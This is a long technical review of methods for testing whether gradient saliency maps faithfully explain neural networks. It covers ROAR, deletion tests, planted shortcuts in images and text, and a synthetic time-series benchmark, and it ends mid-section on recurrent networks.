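Retraining produces a different network from the one the map explains. The new network may learn to use pixels that the original did not use, and this matters most when the image contains the same information twice.

Suppose every input has four features, of which A and D are copies of the label and the other two are noise. If the original network uses only A, a correct map ranks A first and the other three equally. Removing the top-ranked half might then delete A and one noise feature, and a retrained network would predict the label from D with perfect accuracy. Random removal deletes both copies in one input out of six, and the retrained network has to guess on those inputs. With two equally common labels, its accuracy falls to about 92 percent, so random removal scores better on this test than a correct map.

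Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem for models that ignore some of their inputs, and say that recomputing the map after each round of retraining would solve it. They consider ROAR valid for deep networks, where every input can contribute to the prediction. This argument is only partly convincing, because a network that can use every pixel may still rely almost entirely on one of two redundant cues.

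The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the class. If a map outlines a bird exactly, the blank area has the shape of a bird, and a retrained network can learn to recognise the outline. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this leak strongly affects the results. Their alternative, ROAD, fills in the deleted pixels from neighbouring ones to make the deleted area harder to detect. It needs no retraining and reduces computation by up to 99 percent.

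A further objection concerns how scattered the removed pixels are. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two kinds of random removal on CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species. One removed scattered pixels, the other a single rectangle of the same total area:

| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
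| Accuracy, random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

Neither ranking uses any information about the network, yet the rectangle is an excellent explanation by ROAR's standard. This is because deleting scattered pixels leaves neighbours that show much the same thing, whereas deleting a large block removes most of those neighbours too.

Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of several methods before running ROAR. Blurring uses neither the network nor the image, so it can't add information about how the network decides, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. ROAD had the same bias, and blurring improved its score in 78 of 81 comparisons. Before any blurring, the roughness of a method's masks accounted for 82 to 95 percent of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and the share of the input removed.

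They also give a proof by example. The label always equals the first of two inputs, and the original map marks either the first or the second input, depending on the model. If a processing step makes every map mark the first input, removing the marked input always removes the information that determines the label. ROAR then gives a perfect score, even though the processed map is the same for every model and so explains none of them.

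These results make the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad harder to interpret. Their accuracies of 12.40 and 9.23 percent on Birdsnap are far below the 38.12 percent for random pixels, but above the 5.3 percent for a random rectangle on the other bird dataset. The datasets and training differ, so the comparison isn't direct, but it shows that Hooker and colleagues' random control was too easy to beat for any map whose high scores lie close together.

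ROAR can still show that a set of pixels holds information about the class that the rest of the image can't replace, if removing those pixels lowers accuracy more than removing random regions of similar shape. This result reflects the data as much as the network. High accuracy after retraining shows much less, because the map may have correctly identified pixels that the original network used, even though the retrained network can get the same information from other pixels.

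### Agreement between settings and images

ROAR evaluates a method over a whole dataset, but a user usually has one map of one image. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) therefore excluded ROAR from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, which examined whether tests of faithfulness give consistent results. They used a small convolutional network with 86 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and computed maps for all 10,000 test images. The methods were the absolute value of the gradient, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition (which passes scores backward by its own rules) and a version of SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. An edge detector and 100 random orderings served as controls.

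They deleted up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, one at a time, by replacing them with either the average colour or random colours. With the average colour, gradient times input ranked first, and the plain gradient tied with deep Taylor decomposition. With random colours, SHAP ranked first, and the plain gradient ranked above deep Taylor decomposition.

Tomsett and colleagues also deleted the *lowest*-ranked pixels first, which should barely change the class score if the map is good. This reversed the ranking of the methods. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times input came last. They suggest that edge-like maps rank large areas of uniform colour low, and that replacing these areas with the average colour removes little useful information. An edge detector can therefore get an excellent score without using the network.

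To measure agreement between images, they ranked the methods separately for each image and computed Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

The measure of agreement is 1 if every image gives the same ranking of methods and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in any setting was 0.48, but this included the edge detector, which raised the agreement by consistently ranking low. Without the edge detector, the same setting gave 0.37, and random colours gave 0.13. So a method that ranks best on average may do worse than its rivals on the particular image a user cares about.

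Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, found more agreement on ImageNet photographs. They varied the replacement value and whether they deleted single pixels or small squares, and the scores under different settings correlated at 0.78 to 0.97. They conclude that the settings have only a limited effect on rankings. Their results may differ from those of Tomsett and colleagues partly because they continued deleting until the whole image was gone. The correlations may also mostly reflect differences between the images. If the network recognises one photograph robustly and another barely, the scores for the two photographs will differ under every setting, whichever map is better.

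Deletion and insertion scores, however, ranked methods very differently. Vandersmissen and Oramas compared eight methods, not including the plain gradient. On ResNet-50, integrated gradients had the best deletion score (0.059) but came seventh on insertion (0.50), while RISE had the best insertion score (0.642) but came sixth on deletion (0.134). With both scores aligned so that higher meant better, the correlations between them ranged from −0.64 to −0.72. These results are a practical counterpart to Shanklin and colleagues' proof that removing the highlighted part and keeping it can rank explanations in opposite orders.

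Much of the conflict comes from how finely a map divides the image. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. It prefers deletion because the first few damaged images are still close to the original, whereas insertion starts with an image far from it. This is reasonable, but the paper's own method also does best on deletion. When Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred the integrated gradients maps, the insertion score improved from 0.50 to 0.55 and the deletion score worsened from 0.059 to 0.134.

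Blurring therefore worsens results on ordinary deletion but improves them on ROAR. This is probably because scattered grey pixels disrupt a network that wasn't trained on them, much as an adversarial attack would, while a retrained network learns to use the pixels around them.

### A test on breast scans

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined the same difficulties in medical imaging. They used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained a vision transformer on 792 scans and tested seven saliency methods, not including the plain gradient, on 116. The transformer was only 57 percent accurate, but it separated malignant cases from the rest fairly well.

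They replaced patches with extreme black, extreme white or the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth option, attention masking, excludes a patch from the transformer's internal calculations and so needs no replacement value. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights across layers, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients over locations. Some of the deletion scores follow (lower is better).

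| | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random control | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scored about the same as the random control, with HiResCAM slightly worse. Black patches apparently disrupt the classifier so much that their position hardly matters. With attention masking, the same maps were clearly better than random. Someone who had tested only with black patches would have concluded that none of these maps works.

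Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking depends on the replacement. The evidence for this is thin for the two leading methods, which swap places by margins of a hundredth or less and have overlapping confidence intervals in every column. The change in distance from the random control is the stronger finding. Attention masking also works only for transformers, and a scan with most of its patches missing may still be unlike anything in the training data.

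The other pitfall they describe is that the test tracks the probability of one class, so it favours maps made for that class. Some attention maps are the same for every class, whereas Grad-CAM makes a separate map for "malignant". They therefore averaged the gradient-based maps over all three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random control's 0.512, and Gradient Attention Rollout's rose from 0.336 to 0.409, about level with last-layer attention at 0.407. Much of the original lead seems to have come from using class-specific maps. But the averaged versions also used absolute gradients instead of discarding negative values, so the loss of class information may not explain the whole change.

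### What a deletion ranking is worth

A deletion test ranks saliency maps by how much a network's score falls when the pixels they highlight are replaced with one particular colour, in batches of one particular size. The ranking can help someone choose between maps of similar coarseness for one network. It doesn't establish which method is more faithful in general, and small differences in the average score don't show which map is better for an individual image.

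Researchers still rely on these scores. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) measure faithfulness by deletion and insertion, while acknowledging that both create inputs the model was not trained on. They sensibly add tests of localisation and of randomised weights, which have different weaknesses.

A low rank in such a table may be weak evidence against the plain gradient, even as a measure of which inputs the network needs. Vandersmissen and Oramas raised SmoothGrad's insertion score from 0.387 to 0.565 just by blurring its maps, a larger gain than many new methods are likely to achieve. A paper that claims to improve on the gradient should therefore also compare its method with a blurred gradient map and with random regions as coarse as those its method highlights, using more than one way of replacing the removed inputs.

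## Planted shortcuts in images and text

Developers often want to use a saliency map to check whether a model relies on the wrong cue. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of X-ray scanner. Such a cue, called a shortcut or spurious cue, predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task.

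To test whether a saliency map would expose a shortcut, experimenters add a cue to the training data that predicts the label, such as a hospital tag in an image. They train a network and confirm that it uses the cue, for instance by adding the cue to new images and counting how many predictions change. Then they check how highly the map ranks the cue. This test doesn't require damaging the input, as a deletion test does, and the experimenters know at least one part of the input that matters to the network. They also need a second network that doesn't use the cue, because a map might highlight hospital tags whether or not the network uses them.

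### A digit and a decoy

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduces BlockMNIST, a dataset in which each image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a decoy, a square pattern of lines unrelated to the class. The trained networks reached 99.99 percent accuracy, and blanking out the decoy changed almost none of their predictions.

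The gradient maps of two ordinary networks, a ResNet-18 and a multi-layer perceptron, nevertheless highlighted both the pattern and the digit, while those of adversarially trained versions highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the changing position of the digit was responsible. They built a second dataset with the digit always on top, and the ordinary networks' maps for those images highlighted only the digit. They call the effect *feature leakage*, meaning that the map for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images.

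A simpler dataset shows how this happens. Each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which is also the label, and all the others are 0. A network can solve this task by adding up the first five numbers. Take the input

(0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

The sum is 1, and its gradient is 1 for each of the first five numbers and 0 for the rest. Only the third number indicates the label, but raising any of the first five by 0.01 would raise the sum by 0.01. Shah and colleagues prove a general version of this result for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. They show that at least one of the solutions that separate the classes by the widest margin has a gradient that is equally large everywhere the evidence can appear and zero everywhere else.

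A network trained adversarially can't simply add the numbers. In the team's experiment, the attacker could change each number by 0.35, so five changes could lower the sum by 1.75, from 1 to −0.75. A robust network has to respond to a number only when it is large, and its gradient then singles out the third number. The team confirmed this experimentally but could only conjecture the exact form of the robust solution.

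Shah and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks grossly violate the assumption that inputs with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. In the list of ten numbers, however, the gradient measures sensitivity exactly. Gradient times input, which measures contribution, would give 1 to the third number and 0 to all the others. The leak misleads anyone who reads a sensitivity map as a list of the evidence in a particular image, as most people do.

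The BlockMNIST networks also may not have ignored the pattern. Occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the output changes, highlighted it too. So did integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. Blanking out the pattern didn't change the predicted labels, but it may have changed the logits.

The team adapted ROAR for ordinary images, where nobody knows which pixels matter. They ranked each image's pixels by absolute slope, trained one network on only the highest-ranked pixels and another on only the lowest-ranked, and subtracted the second accuracy from the first. A random ranking gives a difference of zero on average. For ResNets with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever they kept less than about 40 percent of the pixels, so the lowest-ranked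 pixels were more useful. A multi-layer perceptron did no better than random on Fashion MNIST, but its difference was positive on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. With 20 percent of the pixels, three further architectures had differences of about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training and roughly 15 after adversarial training.

The scattered pixels of ordinary gradient maps probably account for part of this gap. Scattered pixels from either end of the ranking show much the same picture, which pushes the difference towards zero but wouldn't make it negative.

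### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues planted cues that a hospital might overlook. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

To confirm that a network used the cue, they added the cue to images that the network had not assigned to the cue's class and measured how often the prediction switched to that class. They counted a network as relying on the cue if the prediction switched more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10 percent of the time for every cue and class.

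They then compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the cue, using SSIM, the structural similarity index from the 2018 tests. They treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. The results for the plain gradient, on images containing the cue, were as follows:

| | Bone age | Knee | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, network that relies on it | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
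| Tag, normal network | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Blur, network that relies on it | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

The first two rows show that the map highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. On the dog photographs, it matched the ideal map better for the normal network than for the one that relied on the tag. A developer who saw a bright tag could not tell which kind of network had produced the map. Guided backpropagation scored higher on the tag, at 0.76 to 0.88, but also reached 0.61 to 0.81 for normal networks. None of the four methods tested, which also included SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, reliably revealed the blur.

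A sharp, bright tag may change a normal network's logits without changing its prediction. Some of these false alarms may therefore be correct measurements of sensitivity, though they are still false alarms for a developer.

Developers who don't suspect a tag may examine only X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the two kinds of network's maps on images without the cue. High similarity (SSIM) would mean that nothing in the map could alert the developer. For the plain gradient and the tag, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, but they concluded that the methods fail to reveal unknown cues. The conclusion is plausible, since a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, but these figures are poor evidence for it. Noise lowers SSIM, and two normal networks trained separately might differ just as much, a comparison the published table doesn't include.

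*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues after all, and proposes a measure for comparing how well different types of explanation do so. Adebayo and colleagues give narrower advice for confirming a shortcut that a developer already suspects. The developer should choose images that contain the cue and compute the map for the class that the cue predicts. Because the maps can give false alarms, the developer should also test the suspicion directly by adding the cue to other images and checking whether the predictions change.

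### Whether people notice

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV explanations, a ranking of the training images by their influence on the prediction, or only the predictions. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a user-defined concept, such as a tag. Some participants also received a warning about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median answers.

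| | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had received a warning and saw TCAV rejected the network with the shortcut. People who saw SmoothGrad rated that network 3, the middle of the scale, which was one point lower than the rating from people who saw only predictions. A warning didn't lower the SmoothGrad group's rating further.

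The study didn't show participants the plain gradient, whose noisier maps would probably have been harder to read. A map can also be correct even if users do poorly with it. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier work in which people struggled to find a linear house-price model's mistakes even though they could see its coefficients, which describe the model completely.

### From a word's vector to one score

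Text makes it easier to plant a cue, because a made-up word has no blurred edges and takes up exactly one position. But each word or word piece (a *token*) enters the network as a vector, called its embedding, so its slopes still have to be combined into one score. With only two numbers per token, the common rules work like this:

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
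| Gradient | (4, −3) | (1, 1) |
| L2 norm: square root of the sum of squares | **5** | 1.4 |
| L1 norm: sum of absolute values | **7** | 2 |
| Mean | 0.5 | **1** |
| Dot product with the embedding | −2 | **3** |

The L2 norm of the gradient is the steepest rate at which the output can change as the embedding moves, so it measures sensitivity and has no sign. The dot product is gradient times input, summed over the embedding. The mean is hard to justify because it measures how the output changes when all the numbers in the embedding rise together, and raising them together has no particular meaning. Positive and negative slopes also cancel in the mean, as they did in the summed scores that complicated the randomisation tests on text.

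All of these scores share the difficulty that slightly moving an embedding usually doesn't produce another word, whereas slightly brightening a pixel produces another possible photograph.

### Saliency or attention

Many networks for text use an attention mechanism, which computes a weighted average of the tokens' representations, with one positive weight per token. Researchers have often presented these weights as explanations. Bastings and Filippova argue in a 2020 position paper that a developer who wants to know which words mattered for a prediction should use a saliency method instead.

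Their main argument is that by the time a recurrent network applies its attention weights, each token's representation already includes information from other tokens. In "not a good film", a large weight on "film" could reflect the words before it. A gradient follows the whole path from the original embedding to the output. Computing it takes one line of code and one backward pass, so attention is little more convenient.

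Some experiments cast doubt on attention weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace found that the weights often didn't correlate with gradient-based scores, and that very different weights could lead to the same prediction. Pruthi and colleagues trained networks to give certain words little attention while still relying on them. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that such results don't rule out attention as an explanation in every case. Most of the debate also concerned text classifiers, which lose little accuracy when their attention weights are random, but a translation model does much worse when its weights are made uniform.

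A low correlation with the gradient is evidence against attention only if the gradient is right. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers judge attention by gradients instead of using the gradients themselves. They argue convincingly about which kind of method addresses the developer's question, but they don't show that any particular saliency method answers it correctly, and they endorse none. They also point out that scoring each word separately explains a prediction only in a narrow sense, and can't show, for example, that "not" and "good" matter as a pair.

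### Planted words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested the methods with made-up tokens. They used two sets of film reviews, SST2 with about 20 tokens per text and IMDB with about ten times as many, and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

- A single token determines the label.
- A token determines the label only if a second token is also present.
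- Two tokens appear together, and their order determines the label.

They added these examples to the original data, making each dataset 20 percent larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that one token alone would not indicate the label.

The experiment used two kinds of network, BERT and a recurrent network called an LSTM. On test texts where only the shortcut predicted the label, every network trained on data containing the shortcut was at least 99.7 percent accurate, while networks trained on the original data scored 50 percent, which is chance. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. This is strong evidence that the networks had learned the shortcut and still did their original task.

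Precision is the share of planted tokens among the top-ranked tokens. If there are two planted tokens and only one is in the top two, the precision is 0.5. The table shows averages over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, with the lowest and highest values in brackets. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's predictions for many copies of the text with words masked out.

| | BERT | LSTM |
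|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.98 (0.87–1.00) | 0.61 (0.37–1.00) |
| Gradient, mean | 0.42 (0.38–0.45) | 0.35 (0.20–0.60) |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 (0.29–0.59) | 0.82 (0.35–1.00) |
| Integrated gradients, best choice of reference input for BERT | 0.66 (0.47–0.99) | 0.84 (0.71–1.00) |
| LIME, 3,000 masked copies | 0.83 (0.59–1.00) | 0.85 (0.66–1.00) |

Integrated gradients uses mask tokens as the reference input for BERT and unknown-word tokens for the LSTM. On the LSTM, a random ranking had a precision of at most 0.10.

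For BERT, taking the norm of the plain gradient was clearly the best method, and the L1 and L2 norms performed almost equally well. Taking the mean instead more than halved precision. Bastings and colleagues suggest this explains why an earlier study, which used the mean, found single planted tokens only 12 to 13 percent of the time.

The methods ranked differently on the LSTM. The gradient norm was excellent for single tokens in the film reviews, but with two tokens its precision was close to 0.5 on all three datasets because it typically found one and missed the other. For ordered pairs in IMDB reviews, a reader would have had to check the top 50 tokens on average to find both. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy, but they didn't test this.

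They also report that using probabilities instead of logits did not change the results for the gradient norm. This is expected, because with two classes the choice only rescales the gradient. The choice can change the ranking from integrated gradients, because the scale factor varies along the integration path.

These results are the best evidence so far that gradient saliency can expose a shortcut, at least in BERT. However, they come from one training run per setting, and the cues were unusually clean because they completely determined the label and never occurred in the original texts. The protocol also lacks a false-alarm test like the one with hospital tags. Rare or new tokens might have large gradients even in a network that doesn't rely on them, and it would have been easy to add a ranking of tokens from such a network.

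### Large language models

BERT has about 110 million weights, far fewer than current language models. These newer models generate text one token at a time, and researchers usually differentiate the logit or probability of the generated token. Recent results for the plain gradient are mostly unfavourable.

*TracLLM* (2025) looks for the passages in a long context that led to a particular answer. Its gradient baseline scores each passage by summing the L1 norms of its tokens' gradients. The paper reports that the gradient is noisy and performs poorly. Some of the poor performance may also come from the summing, which favours long passages because norms are never negative. *GrAInS* (2025) uses token scores to decide how to steer a model's output, and found integrated gradients more reliable than the plain gradient or SmoothGrad.

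*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 cases in which a model had produced a wrong token. It masked the input tokens that each method ranked highest until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This worked in 58 cases with the plain gradient and in all 60 with two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. The gradient's scores were also more spread out, which the paper treats as a weakness, although a concentrated map isn't necessarily correct.

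*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) removed tokens from the input of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All the competing methods, including three based on gradients, did much worse on IMDB reviews than on the other tasks. In these reviews, many words contribute to the sentiment.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why gradients can fail such tests. Suppose the log-probability of the next token is the product of two inputs, both equal to 1. Each slope is 1, so the gradient predicts a drop of 2 if both inputs fall to zero, but the actual drop is 1. HETA therefore adds second derivatives, which describe how the slopes change.

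Tests that remove tokens have the same weaknesses as tests that delete pixels. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adds that a method can score better because its altered texts retain more information, and proposes comparing methods at equal levels of retained information. None of these comparisons uses a cue that the experimenters planted and then confirmed the model was using, which is the main strength of the BERT experiment. They are not enough to conclude that the gradient norm can't find a shortcut in a large language model.

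### Training the network to produce a better map

If a map reveals a shortcut, researchers can penalise the network for it during training. Dembinsky and colleagues tested whether this changes what the network relies on or only what the map shows. They pasted pictures of clothing from Fashion MNIST onto CIFAR-10 photographs and planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch in the corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole image. In training, the shortcut matched the garment's class 50, 80 or 95 percent of the time. In the main test, it matched only as often as expected by chance.

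They compared two ways of giving the network the garment's location. One acts on the gradient map, either by penalising gradients outside the garment or by rewarding a map that matches the garment's outline. The other changes the training data, and the most successful change was adding copies of the images that show only the garment.

Acting on the map increased the share of attribution that fell on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but it improved accuracy when the shortcut was absent by at most 1.6 points. Training on the isolated garments improved that accuracy by up to 4.8 points but changed the maps less. These figures probably overstate the benefits of both approaches, because in the main analysis the strength of each penalty was chosen by its accuracy on the test itself.

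To see what the networks relied on, Dembinsky and colleagues tested them on images with only the garment or only the shortcut. Training on isolated garments shifted performance towards the garment most consistently, especially for patches and strongly predictive backgrounds. It worked less well for the tint, which also colours the garment and so remains when the background is removed. Acting on the saliency map had smaller and less consistent effects. The improvement in the maps also didn't fully carry over to other explanation methods. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients improved in similar ways to the plain gradient, but occlusion, LIME and SHAP improved less.

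A deletion test, which replaced pixels with the average colour, gave mixed results. When the background matched the class 95 percent of the time, training on isolated garments made the network more accurate and more reliant on the garment, but the scores of all six explanation methods fell. The scores may have been affected because these networks were trained on garments surrounded by that same average colour, although a version of the test with random noise led to similar conclusions.

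The corner patch shows the risk of training on the map. The original networks used the patch, so their maps could highlight it and warn a developer. When Dembinsky and colleagues combined all four of their training objectives, the networks relied less on the patch and the maps shifted towards the garment, but the deletion scores fell. They think the maps changed more than the networks' behaviour did. A developer who looked only at the new maps could then miss that the network still partly used the patch.

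## Time series classification: the 2020 synthetic benchmark and its successors

In the image and text experiments, researchers planted a cue in real data. Time series allow a cleaner design because experimenters can generate the whole dataset, so they know where the evidence is and what the series would look like without it. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) used such data to compare ten saliency methods, including the plain gradient, on four types of network. They concluded that the methods generally fail to show which features matter at which time.

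### Seventy datasets with a planted signal

Each series in the benchmark is a table of 50 features by 50 time steps, or 2,500 entries. One of seven random processes generates the background, for example Gaussian noise, noisy sine waves, or autoregressive series, in which each value depends on the one before. In most datasets, the team then added 1 to the informative entries for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They used ten layouts, which gives 70 datasets:

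- *Middle Box* and *Moving Box* have a rectangle of informative entries, either in a fixed place or in a different place in each series. Each comes in a normal size (more than 35 percent of the entries) and a small one (less than 10 percent).
- *Rare Time* has a signal in most features during a short window, and *Rare Feature* has one in a few features during most time steps. Both come in fixed and moving versions, with less than 5 percent of the entries informative.
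- In the two *positional* layouts, the class depends on where the signal is and not on its value.

The networks were an LSTM, an LSTM with "input-cell attention" (which at each step also receives a weighted mix of all earlier inputs), a temporal convolutional network and a transformer. Not every network learned every task, and the paper reports results only for networks with accuracy above 95 percent.

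Even a network with that accuracy may not use the whole planted signal. With Gaussian noise, the average of three informative entries has the right sign about 96 percent of the time, and a normal-sized box contains more than 875 such entries. A map that highlights only a few could correctly show which entries the network uses. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a network may not need every informative feature, so they combined the planted positions with a masking test.

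### Masking by share of the total score

Ismail and colleagues removed inputs by their share of the map's total score, whereas deletion tests usually remove a fixed number of top-ranked inputs. They went down the ranking until the scores added up to 10 percent of the total, masked those entries and measured the network's accuracy, then did the same for 20 percent, and so on up to 100. They did this because scores fall roughly exponentially with rank, so entries adjacent in the ranking can have very different scores.

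The 2020 benchmark replaced each masked entry with a new value from the background process, which avoids the grey patches that masking leaves in image tests. The paper says that the masked series therefore still follow the training distribution. This is true of each entry separately, but a series with half a box or no signal never occurs in training.

Precision is the share of highlighted entries that are informative, and recall is the share of informative entries that the map highlights. The benchmark weights both by the scores themselves. Suppose a map has five entries with a total score of 10, and the test masks 80 percent of it:

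| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 | Entry 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Informative | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Masked | yes | yes | no | no | no |

The weighted precision is 5 / (5 + 3) = 0.63, and the weighted recall is 5 / (5 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.77. Simple counting would give 0.50 and 0.33. The weighting makes recall lenient, because an informative entry with a score of zero drops out of the formula. If entries 3 and 4 had scores of zero, the weighted recall would be 1.

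The benchmark summarises the results at all masking levels as the areas under the precision curve (AUP), the recall curve (AUR) and the precision-recall curve (AUPR). The random control shuffles the scores of a randomly chosen method.

### Right time step, wrong features

The maps mostly highlighted the right time steps, but within those steps they highlighted nearly every feature, informative or not. With time plotted from left to right, the planted signal is a small box, but the map shows a vertical stripe. When Ismail and colleagues scored time steps and features separately, AUPR was higher for time steps. For features, recall was very high and precision very low.

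They also found that the type of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of saliency method did. For the LSTM, masking the highest-scoring entries lowered accuracy about as much as masking random ones. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, later published averages for ten of these datasets with the random control's score subtracted, so zero means no better than chance:

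| | Gradient, AUP | Gradient, AUR | Integrated gradients, AUP | Integrated gradients, AUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.113 | −0.017 | −0.083 | 0.062 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.060 | 0.075 | 0.188 | 0.185 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.106 | 0.125 | 0.233 | 0.191 |
| Transformer | −0.054 | 0.102 | 0.061 | 0.182 |

The plain gradient's precision varies by 0.219 between networks, but precision also depends on the method. For the temporal convolutional network, the precision of the six gradient-based methods in the 2021 paper ranges from 0.088 for SmoothGrad to 0.263 for DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over several reference inputs.

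Integrated gradients and DeepSHAP may have had an unfair advantage, because they take account of how far each input is from a reference input. With Gaussian noise, adding or subtracting 1 raises an entry's average absolute value by about 46 percent. A map of the data's absolute values, made without the network, would put about 44 percent of its total score on a box covering 35 percent of the entries. The random control lacks this advantage because its scores are shuffled. A fairer control for these methods would multiply random scores by the input.

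Feature leakage, as on BlockMNIST, may also have lowered the plain gradient's scores. A network could solve the Moving Box task by adding up all 2,500 entries, because a normal-sized box moves the sum by more than 875 in either direction, while Gaussian noise moves it by only about 50. The network's saliency map would give every entry the same score, so its precision would be no better than chance. The benchmark doesn't show how close the trained networks came to this solution.

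In most cases, the methods whose masking reduced accuracy fastest had the lowest precision and recall in identifying the planted positions. Ismail and colleagues conclude that a steep fall in accuracy doesn't show that a method has found the features the model uses. Their replacement values were much more realistic than the grey pixels used in most image tests, so their conclusion applies to those tests as well.

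### The same data as an image

To find out whether the data or the networks were responsible, the team treated the series as images and trained an ordinary convolutional image network on them. This network's gradient maps gave the highest scores to entries that were informative in both time and feature, whereas the temporal convolutional network's maps favoured the right time steps regardless of feature.

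They also fed MNIST digits to the temporal convolutional network in three forms: 28 features by 28 steps, 2 features by 392 steps, and a single feature over 784 steps. Only the maps for the single feature were easy to read. They conclude that saliency maps fail when the input has both a time axis and a feature axis, because the maps conflate the two. They warn that this is not a recommendation to treat time series as images, which often makes the model less accurate.

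Ismail and colleagues left the mathematical mechanism open. One possible cause is weight sharing. A temporal convolutional network uses the same input weights at every time step, so in the simplest case an entry's slope is its feature's weight multiplied by how strongly the output depends on that step. If an informative feature has a weight of 1 and a noise feature still has a weight of 0.5 from its random starting value, their slopes are 10 and 5 at a step where the output's dependence is 10, and 0.1 and 0.05 at a step where it is 0.1. The noise feature at the important step then outranks the informative feature everywhere else, which produces a stripe. An image network also slides its filters along the feature axis, so it has no separate input weight for each feature. This explanation is a guess, and the pattern would be less simple with many hidden units.

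### Vanishing saliency in recurrent networks

The LSTM's poor results have a better-understood cause. In a recurrent network, an early input can affect the output only through all the later steps, and the chain rule multiplies their slopes together. Take a network that remembers a single number:

h_t = a × h_{t−1} + x_t

If the output is the final h, its slope with respect to an input k steps before the end is aᵏ:

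| Steps before the end | 0 | 10 | 50 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope if a = 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |
| Slope if a = 0.99 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

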